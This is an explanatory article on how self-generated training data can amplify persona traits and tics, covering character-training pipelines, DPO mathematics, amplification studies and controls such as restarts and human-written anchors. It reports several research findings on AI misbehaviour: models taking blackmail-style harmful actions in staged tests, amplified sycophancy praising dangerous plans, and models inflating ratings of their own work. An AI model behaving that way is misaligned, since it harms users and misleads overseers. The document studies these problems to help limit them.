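# Human-written data and diversity controls for limiting persona drift in self-generated training data

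## How a model comes to write its own character training data

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, starts out as a program that predicts the next word of a text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, and the resulting base model can continue almost any document but has no settled way of answering a person. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. *Post-training*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing, explains that this step is needed because predicting words well is a different goal from being helpful and harmless.

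Character training is post-training meant to give an assistant stable traits, values and manner. A persona trait is a disposition that shows across many answers, such as warmth, flattery or playfulness. A tic is a specific word, phrase or sentence pattern that a model overuses. Users care a good deal about an assistant's character. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o because the model had begun to flatter everyone. When the company withdrew GPT-4o altogether that August, protests led it to restore the model for paying users within about 24 hours. Lambert recounts both episodes in *Lecture 13* of a 2026 course on post-training.

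Models now write much of the text that gives a model its character. Self-generated training data is text that a model, or its direct predecessor, has written and that developers then use to train it. This text costs little to produce, and developers can request it for specific traits. The risk is that a model with a slight excess of some habit writes text with the same excess, training on that text strengthens the habit, and the next batch may contain more of it. Each cycle of generating data, selecting from it and training on it is called a round, and amplification is a rise in the rate or strength of a trait or tic from round to round. A quirk trained into one persona can also surface throughout a deployed model, as *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) notes of an OpenAI case involving goblins. A related worry is model collapse, a loss of quality or diversity in models trained repeatedly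 on model-written data. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (2026) found that naive repeated self-training improved neither word prediction nor task scores.

### Two ways to train on an answer

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the simpler method, the developer collects prompts with example answers and adjusts the model's weights to make each successive word of the answers more probable. The model picks up whatever the answers have in common, whether a warm tone or a pet phrase, because the training objective does not distinguish between the two.

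Direct preference optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023, needs two answers to every prompt, one chosen and one rejected. Earlier practice was to train a separate reward model to score answers and then use reinforcement learning to push the scores up. DPO pursues the same objective without either component, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains. For a single pair, training minimizes

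loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(c) / π₀(c)) − log(π(r) / π₀(r)) ] )

where π(c) and π(r) are the probabilities that the model in training gives to the chosen and the rejected answer, π₀ stands for the same probabilities under a frozen copy of the starting model, σ is the logistic function (it maps any number to a value between 0 and 1), and β controls how tightly training holds the model to the frozen copy. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains ground on the rejected one. What DPO teaches, then, is the contrast between two texts, including any differences that nobody intended.

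### The Open Character Training pipeline

The fullest public account of character training is *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), an academic project with open code, data and models. The researchers trained 11 personas into three small models that had already gone through ordinary post-training (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B). The personas include sarcastic, loving, sycophantic and deliberately malicious assistants.

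Each persona starts with a constitution, a hand-written list of about ten first-person statements. One line for the humorous persona begins, "I am comfortable acknowledging my own imperfections humorously". The researchers revised the wording after seeing how early trained models behaved, so this step involves more human judgment than any other in the process.

The second stage is DPO, with a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, as the teacher. Its system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation) contains the constitution, presents the traits as the assistant's own, and forbids any comment on them. The researchers also write the opening words of the teacher's private reasoning, so that it starts by considering how to express the traits. The teacher's in-character answers become the chosen ones. The student, the small model being trained, answers the same prompts without that instruction,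 and its answers become the rejected ones. Some of the prompts come from LIMA, a public instruction dataset, and the rest come from a list specific to each constitution. People wrote several prompts for every statement in the constitution, and another model, Llama 3.3 70B, extended the list. The researchers remove the system prompt and the reasoning before training, so the student learns to answer in character without being instructed to.

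In the third stage, the student writes its own training data. The researchers use ten prompts that ask it to reflect on itself, for instance by writing a Wikipedia-style biography, a diary entry or a letter to an earlier version. They sample 1,000 answers to each, for a total of 10,000 self-reflections. They also generate 2,000 ten-turn conversations in which the model plays both sides. Half of these start by telling the two copies that they are free to pursue whatever they want, and the other half by inviting them to introspect. Conversations with fewer turns were dull, and those with more turns were more likely to become esoteric. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the student on all 12,000 transcripts in one supervised pass.

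| Text | Writer | Role in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constitution | People | None directly; the writing model sees it during generation |
| LIMA prompts | Mostly people | Question only |
| Prompts for each constitution | People, then Llama 3.3 70B | Question only |
| In-character answers | Teacher (GLM 4.5 Air) | Chosen answers in DPO |
| Plain answers | Student before training | Rejected answers in DPO |
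| Ten reflection prompts | People | Question only |
| 10,000 self-reflections | Student after DPO | Answers for fine-tuning |
| 2,000 self-conversations | Student after DPO, both sides | Transcripts for fine-tuning |

People wrote the constitution and many of the questions, but models wrote all the answers that the student learns to imitate in both stages. The teacher's answers come from a different model, GLM 4.5 Air, rather than from the student itself. Because DPO trains on all the differences between the teacher's and student's answers, if GLM 4.5 Air uses certain phrases often, the student can pick them up along with the persona. Maiya and colleagues did not measure whether this happens.

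The self-reflections matter more for drift. The DPO-trained student already has the trait, and before it writes, the researchers also give it a system prompt containing the constitution, which only the teacher had received until then. They then remove the system prompt and train the student on the result. A model with a mild habit, when told to show that habit, will plausibly write text in which the habit is stronger than its own default. It will also invent details about itself. When asked for its biography, a Llama model trained to be nonchalant wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and listed eight guiding principles. Maiya and colleagues want such inventions because they hope the model will learn finer details of the character than the constitution contains. But they describe no filter on the transcripts, so the character picks up some details that nobody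 chose.

The project ran this sequence once for each model and persona, so its results can show how self-written text changes character, but not what a fifth round would do.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

*Claude's Character* (2024), a post by Anthropic about its Claude 3 models, describes a loop with less outside help. Staff drew up a list of traits. Claude then wrote a variety of user messages relevant to each trait, wrote several answers to each message with the traits in view, and ranked its answers by how well they fitted the traits. Anthropic trained a preference model, which scores answers, on those rankings and used it to shape Claude. The pipeline used only synthetic data from Claude. In an interview that Lambert reproduces, Amanda Askell of Anthropic called it constitutional AI "without any human data". Human researchers still wrote the traits and closely checked how each one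 changed the model's behavior.

The ranking step makes Anthropic's pipeline different in kind from the open one. Selection is any step that makes some generated texts more likely than others to enter training, such as ranking, reward or filtering. Maiya and colleagues sort answers by origin and always prefer the teacher's, so their method doesn't favor one teacher answer over another. In Anthropic's pipeline, the same model writes and judges the answers, so neither step would discourage a mannerism that Claude both overuses and scores highly, unless a researcher noticed it. The 2024 post doesn't include measurements that would show whether this happened.

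Two newer disclosures suggest that the practice has grown. In January 2026 Anthropic published a long constitution for Claude and explained that Claude uses it to produce training data, including material that helps a model learn the document, conversations where it might apply, answers that follow it, and rankings of answers. All of this data can be used to train future versions of Claude, so a model can help train its successors as well as itself.

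The other disclosure, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), includes an experiment on a small dataset in which users ask for advice on ethical dilemmas. Claude drafted the prompts, reviewed and improved them, answered them under an instruction to follow the constitution, and rewrote each answer with the relevant passage of the constitution in view. The researchers then removed steps one at a time and measured how often the trained model took a harmful action, such as blackmail, in staged scenarios. Without the prompt improvement step, the rate was 2%, within the error bars of the full procedure. Without the final rewrite, it was 19%, compared with about 1% for the full procedure and 22% for Claude Sonnet 4 before such training. Harmful actions are quite different from traits such as warmth or a verbal tic, but the experiment is good evidence that a selection or editing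 step can determine what a model learns from self-generated data, even when the prompts stay the same.

Little else is public about character training, which Lambert described as "largely unexplored in the public literature" as of mid-2026. The open pipeline's algorithm also differs from current practice. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* (2026) describes how most leading recipes dropped DPO as large-scale reinforcement learning took over, followed by methods that merge several specialist models into one.

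### Measuring consistency of character

Consistency of character is how reliably the intended traits appear across topics, turns, repeated samples and attempts to break the persona. Any control on self-generated data has to be tested for its effect on consistency, because a control that suppresses a tic could also make the intended traits less reliable.

Maiya and colleagues test the last of those conditions most directly. They give each model 500 prompts, each followed by one of eight instructions meant to stop role-play, such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." A classifier predicts which of the 11 personas each answer came from. Models that had the persona only from a system prompt often reverted to generic assistant prose. Activation steering, which adds a trait's direction to the model's internal state as it runs, preserved the persona well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in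 Qwen. The trained models did best on average, and the full pipeline did better than DPO alone.

In a second test, the original, untrained model gives the first answer in a conversation, the user says "Tell me more", and the trained model continues. A bland first answer tends to make the second one bland too. The classifier's F1 score, on which 1 is perfect, was 0.79 for Llama after DPO alone and 0.95 after the full pipeline. For Qwen it rose from 0.66 to 0.86, and for Gemma from 0.84 to 0.95. These are large gains from self-written text, but they don't rule out amplification, because a classifier can recognize a persona by its tics. If the loving model opened every answer with the same endearment, its F1 score would go up.

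GLM 4.5 Air compared pairs of answers and picked the one that was more coherent given the intended traits. It preferred the full pipeline to DPO alone in 77.0% of comparisons for Llama, 75.4% for Qwen and 87.9% for Gemma. The same model had written the chosen answers for DPO, so its judgments are hardly independent. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges risks bias and circularity, and they call for human raters.

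The researchers call the third measure revealed preferences. A system prompt names two traits from a list of about 150, say pedantic and supportive, and tells the model to adopt one without saying which. A judge model infers the choice from the answer. After 25,000 such contests, the traits are ranked by their scores under Elo, the rating system used in chess. The average rank correlation between the three models was 0.44 before character training and 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. The scores also spread out, so the models favoured some traits and avoided others more strongly.

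The rise to 0.87 shows that three different models ended up with similar characters, but it is weaker evidence that any one model behaves consistently from one answer to the next. All three learned from the same teacher and the same constitution, and the experiment does not separate how much each contributed to the convergence. The only evidence on repeated sampling, the remaining part of the definition, is anecdotal. When repeatedly asked for a haiku, the original Llama kept writing about winter and moonlight. In the published examples for the humorous persona, the poem still mentioned snow after DPO, but after the introspective stage it was about popcorn instead.

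Outside tests confirm that character training has its intended effect, but one also found an unintended shift. *EigenBench* (2025), which has models judge one another's answers against a written constitution, gave evidence that the training had worked for the loving version of Llama. *Side Effects of Character Training*, an anonymous 2026 conference submission, applied the same method to the released Qwen models and 11 constitutions. Training on a constitution raised the score on that constitution by 156 Elo points on average. But the sarcastic model also gained 140 points on the misalignment constitution, more than the 115 gained by the model trained to be misaligned. The exact figures should be read with some caution because the scenarios were all moral dilemmas and the judges were all models. Even so, a developer who tracks only the intended trait could miss a shift of this size.

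### Did varied self-conversations limit collapse?

Maiya and colleagues found the self-conversations "drastically more diverse in their prose" than the self-reflections, and they write that this led to better generations after fine-tuning and less severe model collapse. This is reasonable, since a thousand answers to one biography prompt will repeat each other, while two copies talking freely can wander. For example, a pair of sarcastic models produced an extremely detailed account of watching paint dry.

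The remark is best treated as an observation by people who read a lot of transcripts, because no ablation supports it. The published results compare DPO alone with DPO plus both kinds of introspective text. They include no model trained only on self-reflections or only on self-conversations, and no measure of diversity or collapse. The authors leave varying the amount, diversity and source of the introspective data to later work. *Side Effects of Character Training* comes a little closer, with checkpoints taken during training on the loving constitution. Most of the gain in the target trait came during DPO and the introspective stage refined it, but those checkpoints do not separate the two kinds of text either. *A list of research directions in character training*, from 2026, still describes the relative importance of the two kinds as an open question.

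### The loop, and where a developer can intervene

Repeating the process turns a pipeline into a loop. Meta's Llama 3 is a documented case from general post-training. In each of six rounds, as Interconnects summarizes the recipe, Meta trained a reward model, sampled several answers to every prompt, kept the best, and trained on them with SFT and then DPO. The best models from one round seeded the next. With character data in place of general data, the loop and its five controls look like this:

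```
varied prompts           phrase thinning            human-written text
and personas             style filter or rewrite    earlier rounds' data
     |                          |                          |
     v                          v                          v
 GENERATE  ---------------->  SELECT  ---------------->  TRAIN
     ^                                                     |
     |                                                     |
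     +---------------------  REPEAT  ----------------------+
```

Developers can vary the prompts and personas to change what the model writes when generating the data. Ten reflection prompts are a narrow base for 10,000 texts, and a developer can add more. A character loop should vary the people who ask and the situations they ask about, while keeping the assistant's own persona the same. *Opening the black box of character training* (Lambert, 2025) contrasts general training, where developers use collections of thousands of personas to broaden the data, with character training, where the data should refine "one very narrow personality".

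Thinning repeated phrases and normalizing style both act on existing text. Thinning is the older practice. According to Lambert, early character training included removing "As an AI language model..." from datasets by hand. Style normalization rewrites or filters generated text so that its style matches a chosen reference. The final rewrite in Kutasov and colleagues' procedure also matches text to a reference, in this case a statement of values.

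The other two controls determine what data is combined with the new text for training. A developer can discard the data from earlier rounds (the replace regime) or keep it and add to it (accumulate). This choice is separate from the choice of starting weights. Restarted training starts every round from the same original weights, while continual training starts from the last round's weights, including any habits learned so far. A developer can also include an anchor, which is data from a fixed reference source, usually human-written, in every round. The anchor share is the anchor's fraction of the round's training data. The Open Character Training recipe has human-written questions but no anchor of human-written answers. Human-written answers that limit a tic may also weaken a trait the developer wants, because people seldom write in the intended persona's voice.

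## Checking whether a training loop amplifies traits at all

Every control on a training loop adds expense or makes the model's character less consistent, so a developer should first check whether the loop amplifies any traits. In one set of experiments from 2026, most traits faded or held steady as models trained repeatedly on their own text. In another set from the same year, a gender bias grew whether or not training restarted from the same weights each round. Together, the results suggest that the starting weights and the way texts enter training matter more than whether a model wrote the texts.

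### Seven implanted traits

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) test most directly whether a training loop amplifies traits, in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. (Repeating an idempotent operation changes nothing further.) They fine-tuned models on small sets of model-written examples to give each model one of seven traits: bliss (a mystical, effusive tone), misalignment (here, reckless financial advice), hopelessness, superstitious optimism (which they call "lucky"), sycophancy, cynicism about human nature, and pessimism about NVIDIA's shares. Each of these seed models then wrote the training data for the next model, which wrote the data for the one after it, and so on.

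GPT-4o-mini scored each model from 1 to 100 for trait strength and coherence, using 12 prompts per trait. Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplifying if the trait score in round 4 or later was at least 15 points above the seed model's. That threshold filters out noise from the judge but also misses slow drift. A trait that gained two points a round for six rounds would not count, and a verbal habit like OpenAI's goblins might not change the score at all.

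The experiments used three kinds of training: SFT, synthetic document fine-tuning and DPO. The SFT experiments trained chat models on answers to open-ended questions about work, health and personal decisions. In synthetic document fine-tuning, the model continued neutral opening lines into free-form documents, and its successor trained on those documents. This imitates, at a tiny scale, pretraining on a web full of model-written text. In the main SFT and document experiments, every round restarted from the original weights, so a trait could pass from one round to the next only through the text.

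Amplification under SFT was rare and sensitive to small changes in the setup. The lucky trait grew when the seed model had learned from 24 examples and each round used 30 or 40 new answers, but with 26 seed examples it fell to near zero by round 6. With larger rounds of 250 or 1,000 answers, bliss stayed roughly level, and in longer runs it persisted for at least 20 rounds without growing. Document fine-tuning, tested on three of the traits, produced amplification in 12 of 270 runs (five for bliss, five for NVIDIA and two for misalignment). In the examples from the largest model, Qwen3-32B, traits grew with 30 documents a round but not with 50. A character loop with thousands of texts per round operates under very different conditions.

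Roe and colleagues then repeated SFT runs that had amplified a trait, using new random seeds. With the same seed model, the lucky trait grew again in 0 of 10 attempts and sycophancy in 5 of 10. Neither trait grew when they also retrained the seed model. Across all their SFT replications, 43 of 170 runs amplified a trait with the original seed model, and 1 of 170 did with a retrained one.

The second of those totals is less reassuring than it looks, because a retrained seed model often lacked the trait to begin with and had nothing to amplify. This happened because the researchers had tuned the number of seed examples very finely. For hopelessness, going from 14 examples to 16 was enough to raise the seed model from their 5% threshold to their 40% threshold. The rate of about 25% is more useful for someone whose model already has a visible habit, though it varied widely by trait, from 0 of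 20 for lucky to 20 of 30 for hopelessness.

Traits that did grow under SFT or document training usually wrecked the model. Answers from models with the "lucky" trait turned into strings of emojis, and a Llama model with the "hopeless" trait repeated "I'm sorry" over and over. Roe and colleagues regard this as a natural deterrent, since a developer would almost certainly notice it. But in their appendix, models with amplified sycophancy stayed fluent while they praised plans to stop taking medication or max out every credit card. These models also settled into a template of the form "You're not just X, you're Y". A coherence check could easily have missed both the sycophancy and the template.

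### Why continual DPO amplified

The DPO experiments were set up differently. The first round used 100 seed pairs. Each later round used 40 to 160 pairs, with chosen answers from the latest model and rejected answers from the original one. Each round continued training the same model, so the set-up represents a company that keeps updating one model while its users always prefer the newest version.

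On Qwen3-4B, bliss and lucky rose strongly, in some runs nearly to the maximum. Misanthropy rose moderately and misalignment barely. Traits grew across a wide range of settings, and coherence scores mostly stayed high, although sentences had become much shorter by round 4. The number of plausible next words at each step rose with the trait, so the models were not simply repeating one answer. Trait scores began near the original model's level and the early rounds showed little sign of amplification, so a developer who tested only once, after the first round, would have found no amplification.

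When Roe and colleagues restarted every DPO round from the original weights, the growth in trait scores almost entirely disappeared. The one exception was the setup with a constant learning rate and a large dataset in each round, and even there the scores stopped rising after the second round. For the traits lucky and misanthropy, however, the restarted models mostly stayed close to the original model's score, so they had barely acquired the trait. The experiment shows that restarting prevents a trait from building up, but not that it would hold an established character steady.

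Roe and colleagues explain the difference by saying that a restarted model makes a lossy copy of its predecessor, while continual DPO keeps pushing the model towards its predecessor and away from the original. The DPO loss makes this fairly exact for the first step of a round. At that moment the model in training and its frozen copy are identical, so both log ratios are zero, and an average training step moves the weights in the direction

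(β/2) × ( E[∇ log π(c)] − E[∇ log π(r)] )

where ∇ log π is the change in the weights that would make an answer more probable, and E averages over the chosen answers c or the rejected answers r. When a model samples answers from its own distribution, the average of ∇ log π over those answers is exactly zero, because the model cannot make everything it already writes more probable at once.

In the continual loop the chosen answers are the current model's own, so their term vanishes and leaves a push away from the original model's answers. Every round renews that push, and it does not fade as the trait grows, since growth makes the two models more different. In the restarted loop the rejected answers are the current model's own. Their term vanishes instead, and what remains is a push towards the chosen text, the same direction that SFT would take. Restarted DPO therefore begins as ordinary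 copying. (The cancellation is exact only for plain sampling. Roe and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8, which favours likely words somewhat, and later steps in a round behave less neatly.)

The same reasoning suggests that carrying weights forward is not enough to cause amplification. A model that continues training on an unselected sample of its own text gets no consistent push in any direction. The limited experimental evidence is consistent with this. Continual document fine-tuning on Qwen3-4B produced no clear amplification, and continual SFT differed little from restarted SFT for hopelessness. The lucky trait still grew reliably when the rejected answers came from the model two rounds back instead of the original model.

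A judge can also set the direction in which a model's traits drift. In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B with a form of DPO in which the model answers each prompt several times, another model ranks the answers for helpfulness, and the best and worst become the training pair. Answers kept getting longer, eventually far exceeding those of a model trained with conventional reinforcement learning from human feedback. When the researchers told the judge to prefer concise answers, length grew more slowly and the answers stayed helpful, but a stronger instruction hurt helpfulness. Length is a matter of style, so this result is closer to a verbal tic than most of the evidence on loops. The experiment had no comparison run that restarted from the original weights, so it doesn't show how much of the growth depended on carrying the weights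 forward.

### A gender gap that grew even with restarts

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, studied a bias that nobody had implanted. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 27,752 human-written biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. For five rounds, the model then wrote new biographies and was trained on them. They ran both continual and restarted versions of this loop.

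The researchers generated text in two ways. In seeded generation, the model continued the first 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a real biography, so it wrote a little over half of each text. In few-shot generation, it wrote a whole biography after seeing three human-written examples.

The bias test gave the model held-out human biographies and had it choose between the right profession and a related one, such as nurse or physician. Each profession's gap is the difference in accuracy between men's and women's biographies, and the table gives the root mean square of these gaps in percentage points. The number after the slash is the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%. Round 0 is the shared model after one training run on human text, and the human-only column shows further runs on the same human biographies.

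| Round | Human only | Continual, seeded | Continual, few-shot | Restarted, seeded | Restarted, few-shot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 13.2 / 42.1 | 13.2 / 42.1 | 13.2 / 42.1 | 13.2 / 42.1 | 13.2 / 42.1 |
| 1 | 12.6 / 40.3 | 15.8 / 42.0 | 16.4 / 40.6 | 17.5 / 42.2 | 16.4 / 41.5 |
| 2 | 11.3 / 38.2 | 15.4 / 39.5 | 18.8 / 38.8 | 17.4 / 40.3 | 16.4 / 40.7 |
| 3 | 12.4 / 36.3 | 15.9 / 35.5 | 15.6 / 29.2 | 14.2 / 39.9 | 18.2 / 39.8 |
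| 4 | 12.6 / 34.6 | 20.4 / 33.8 | 13.9 / 26.9 | 18.3 / 39.3 | 19.7 / 39.4 |
| 5 | – | 19.4 / 32.1 | 13.5 / 24.6 | 17.9 / 39.1 | 18.9 / 37.3 |

All 20 rounds on model-written text had a larger gap than any round on human text, so training on the model's own biographies almost certainly made this bias worse. The bias also worsened in the restarted loops. With seeded generation, nearly all of the increase came in the first round, and the gap then fluctuated without a trend. Only the restarted few-shot loop looks like gradual growth from round to round, and its gap increased by at most about three points after round 1.

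Differences that small could easily be noise. Proskurina and colleagues report no repeated runs, and the figures for single professions vary widely between rounds. In the continual seeded loop, the gap for physicians was 29, 15, 5, 44 and 12 points over five rounds. The overall figure squares each profession's gap, so just four professions (attorneys, nurses, pastors and professors) account for about two-thirds of its final value in that loop. The restart point is also unclear, since the paper describes it both as the base model and as the checkpoint already trained on human biographies. If it was the checkpoint, round 1 of the two seeded loops was the same procedure run twice. The overall gaps in those two runs were 15.8 and 17.5, but the gap for people who work as models was −19 points in one and +46 in the other.

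Proskurina and colleagues also argue that bias rises before capability falls, which would make rising bias an early warning of capability loss. They base this partly on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, which kept improving while the gap widened. But they computed perplexity on each round's own training text, and model-written text is easier to predict, so the improvement is weak evidence that the model stayed capable.

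The MMLU scores partly support the claim. In round 1 of the seeded loops, the gap rose by 2.7 and 4.3 points while MMLU moved by less than 0.2. The few-shot loops lost between half a point and two points of MMLU in the same round, so the order is less clear there. MMLU also fell under human-only training. After four further training runs, it was 34.6 on human text and 33.8 in the continual seeded loop. Most of that loop's capability loss therefore seems to come from repeated training on a narrow set of biographies, whoever wrote them. The rise in bias, by contrast, came with the model-written text. The two changes seem to have different causes and may not occur in the same order elsewhere.

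In the continual few-shot loop, the gap peaked at 18.8 in round 2 and then fell to 13.5, almost where it began. Meanwhile, MMLU accuracy fell to chance and accuracy on the biographies fell from 80% to 72%. A developer who tracked only the gap would have concluded that the added bias had gone away.

Results on other measures of bias were mixed. The effect of gender terms on the probability of stereotyped statements doubled in the continual seeded loop, from 0.51 to 1.02. The share of sentence pairs in which the model favoured the stereotyped version fell slightly, from 57.8% to 55.6%. The gap in how well the model predicted men's and women's biographies widened almost as much on human text as on synthetic text. The finding rests mainly on the profession test, which measured gender associations in a model with half a billion parameters. Those associations are very different from warmth or playfulness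 in a chat assistant.

### Where unselected copying leads

Iterated learning, a theory from the study of human language, helps explain why the same kind of loop can weaken one habit and strengthen another. Each learner sees data from the previous learner, forms a hypothesis about what produced it, and generates data for the next. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) works out where such a chain ends up if every learner follows Bayes' rule. Each learner starts with a prior P(h), the probability it gives each hypothesis h before seeing any data. It needs little evidence to adopt a hypothesis with a high prior. After seeing data d, it updates the prior to a posterior P(h|d), which is proportional to P(d|h) × P(h).

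Suppose that learners draw a hypothesis at random from the posterior, and that in some generation the hypotheses happen to follow the prior exactly. The data of that generation then have the distribution P(d), and the next generation holds hypothesis h with probability

Σ P(h|d) P(d) = Σ P(d|h) P(h) = P(h)

with both sums running over all possible data. The distribution has not changed. The prior is thus a resting point, and the chain reaches it from any start, provided that a learner can sometimes come away with a different hypothesis from its teacher's. More data per generation may slow the chain down, but it does not alter the destination.

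Griffiths and Kalish illustrate this with two languages, which one can replace with two manners of answering, plain and effusive. Let the learner's prior for plain be 0.6. Let half of all prompts be uninformative, because both manners give the same answer to them, and let the writer slip into the other manner 5% of the time. If each learner sees a single example, their formulas give

probability of plain after n rounds ≈ 0.6 + 0.40ⁿ × (starting probability − 0.6)

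If a chain starts out wholly effusive, the probability that it is plain is 36%, 50% and 56% after one, two and three rounds. If it starts out wholly plain, that probability is 76%, 66% and 63%. Effusiveness fades in the first chain and grows in the second, although the learners and the procedure are identical. A trait fades if it starts above the level the learner itself tends towards, and grows if it starts below that level.

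If each learner adopts the likeliest hypothesis instead of drawing one at random, the same numbers make plain answers settle at about 95% for any prior between 50% and 95%, so even a slight preference becomes dominant. Ren and colleagues prove a stronger version in which the chain ends in certainty, at a peak of the prior among the hypotheses that the selection step allows. That certainty depends on their further assumptions. In the analysis by Griffiths and Kalish, some variation around the peak normally survives. Both results imply that any step that favours the most typical text, such as sampling at a low temperature, moves a loop from drifting towards the base model's preferences to exaggerating them.

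Ren and colleagues found this drift in language models that learned from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. In one task, a model extended a list of 20 acronyms over repeated generations. Models tend to prefer acronyms that are common words. When at least 4 of the original 20 were common words, more than 90% of the final acronyms were too. When 2 were, the final share was 44%. When the researchers passed on only the acronyms that were uncommon words, the final share of common words was between 22% and 50%. A filter can therefore override the model's prior if someone knows which bias to filter for.

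*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) cautions that fine-tuned networks are not ideal Bayesian learners. The theory also assumes that all learners share one prior. Restarted training roughly meets this condition because each round starts from the same weights. In continual training, the starting weights change each round, so the theorem does not predict a fixed end point, and a habit that becomes dominant in one round can become part of the next round's prior.

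*Eliciting the Priors* runs chains of prompts and treats their outputs as samples from the model's prior once the chain has settled. Because this needs no training, a developer could run such a chain on ordinary user questions before building a loop, to see which manner the base model drifts towards. If it drifts away from the intended character, restarted copying will probably weaken that character. If it drifts towards flattery, a small amount of flattery in the seed data will probably grow.

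Restarting does not stop the text from changing either. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, ran ten restarted rounds on two 7B models, with 50,000 passages a round and five random seeds. They measured how systematically sentence structure followed meaning. The score rose to 0.47 by round 3, then fell to 0.31 by round 10. Filtering the passages for quality on reading tasks sustained this structure, while keeping a random 70% of them did not. The measure has little to do with persona, but the timing is relevant to any check on a loop, because a three-round trial would have shown the opposite trend to the ten-round one.

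### Why the two studies disagree

The theory may explain why these results differ. Roe and colleagues implanted odd traits with a handful of examples, and restarting pulled the models back towards their earlier behaviour. The gender associations were in Qwen2.5 from the start (its gap was 10.3 before any of this training), so copying could strengthen an existing tendency. The same explanation fits the finding in *Bias Amplification* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) that GPT-2 moved steadily to the political right as it trained on its own text, even with measures that held off model collapse, including accumulating data.

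Some of the evidence from Roe and colleagues does not fit the idea that native tendencies grow most easily. Before they implanted anything, Qwen3-4B scored about 23 for sycophancy and 2 for hopelessness, so sycophancy should have grown more reliably. Yet with the seed model fixed, sycophancy grew again in 5 of 40 replications, compared with 20 of 30 for hopelessness. The hopeless models may really have been amplifying repetition, to which language models are prone, and the judge may have scored endless apologies as despair. Testing the idea properly would require putting a native and an implanted trait through the same loop, which neither team did.

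Model size might matter too. The biases grew in GPT-2 and a half-billion-parameter model, while Roe and colleagues used models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. But the tasks also differed, and Roe and colleagues saw much the same fragile pattern in their small and large models. The amount of data is a less likely explanation. Roe and colleagues found that traits stayed level when each round had more data, so the tens of thousands of biographies in Proskurina and colleagues' study should have kept the gender gap steady, but they didn't. The kind of training may matter more than the amount of data, since Proskurina and colleagues updated all of the model's weights and Roe and colleagues trained only a small set of added ones.

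The choice of measure probably explains much of the disagreement. An increase in a gender gap from 13 points to 18 is worth acting on, but a similar increase on the scale that Roe and colleagues used would have counted as no amplification, though the two scales are not equivalent. For now, the most plausible reading is that restarted copying shifts some existing biases modestly, often in the first round, and seldom sets off runaway growth. That would make the two studies compatible.

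Neither study covers the open pipeline's practice of telling the model to show its traits while it writes its own training data. Repeating that instruction in every round would push the model in one direction, much like the preference in continual DPO. But this push would be passed on through the data, so restarting the weights might not stop it. The reassuring SFT results therefore may not apply to such a loop.

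### Which features raise the risk

The table lists features to check before a loop runs, roughly in order of how well the evidence supports them for traits and manner. One of them relates to *Pride and Prejudice* (2024), which had models including GPT-4 and Gemini repeatedly critique and revise their own output. Over up to ten revisions, the models increasingly overrated their own work because they overestimated how much it had improved. The study involved no training, but a model that ranks its own answers for training could make the same mistake.

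| Feature of the loop | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Preference training continues from the last round's weights and favours the newest model's answers | Persona traits grew across many settings (Roe and colleagues) |
| The judge, or the users, like the trait | Answer length grew round by round (Ren and colleagues) |
| The base model already has the tendency | Gender gap and political lean grew (Proskurina and colleagues; Wang and colleagues) |
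| The model judges its own text | Self-ratings became more inflated, without training (*Pride and Prejudice*) |
| Sampling or filtering favours the most typical text | Theory, and faster convergence at low temperature in prompt-only tests (Ren and colleagues) |
| Each round uses only a few dozen texts | Rare, erratic growth, usually with a loss of coherence (Roe and colleagues) |
| The model writes under an instruction to show the trait | Untested over repeated rounds |

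A loop with none of these features may need only monitoring. If it has the first, the developer should restart before trying anything else. Restarting needs no new data, and in the only direct test on persona traits, it removed nearly all of the growth. The drawback is that the model has to relearn the whole character each round from that round's text, so if the dataset is small or weak, intended traits can fade along with unwanted ones. Where a full restart is impractical, Roe and colleagues suggest limiting the number of DPO rounds that build on one another.

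Restarted training is also the right baseline for judging every data control. If a developer adds human-written text to a continual loop and amplification stops, the text may be the cause, but a restart might have worked as well without diluting the character. To isolate the control's effect, the developer needs to compare restarted loops with and without it, keeping everything else the same. Each loop should run for well over three rounds, with several random seeds, because single runs in both 2026 studies were erratic. Since a trait score can fall simply because the model is breaking down, the developer should also log coherence, sentence length, the rate of any known tic and a general capability score.

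Some loops will still need more than a restart, especially those whose judge favors the trait. How much an anchor can offset that selection depends on its share of the data. Roe and colleagues propose, as future work, alternating DPO with supervised training on a fixed, curated dataset, which would act as an anchor. Nobody has yet reported whether this would stop the growth they saw in bliss and lucky.

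## Calculating how much human-written text a loop needs

The share of human-written text a loop needs depends mainly on how strongly the selection step favors the habit in question. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes such a loop mathematically. With a simplified version of its model, a developer can estimate the share on a calculator.

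### Selection without an anchor

In the simplest form of the model, each round has three steps. The current model writes K texts, a judge picks one of them, and the developer trains the next model on many such picks. The judge follows the Bradley-Terry rule, a standard description of noisy choices. If r(x) is the reward, meaning the judge's score for text x, the judge picks x with probability

e^r(x) / (sum of e^r over all K texts in the group)

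With two texts, a reward advantage of about 0.41 means winning 60% of the time.

Let p_t(x) be the probability that the model of round t writes text x. If training reproduces the picked texts perfectly, then

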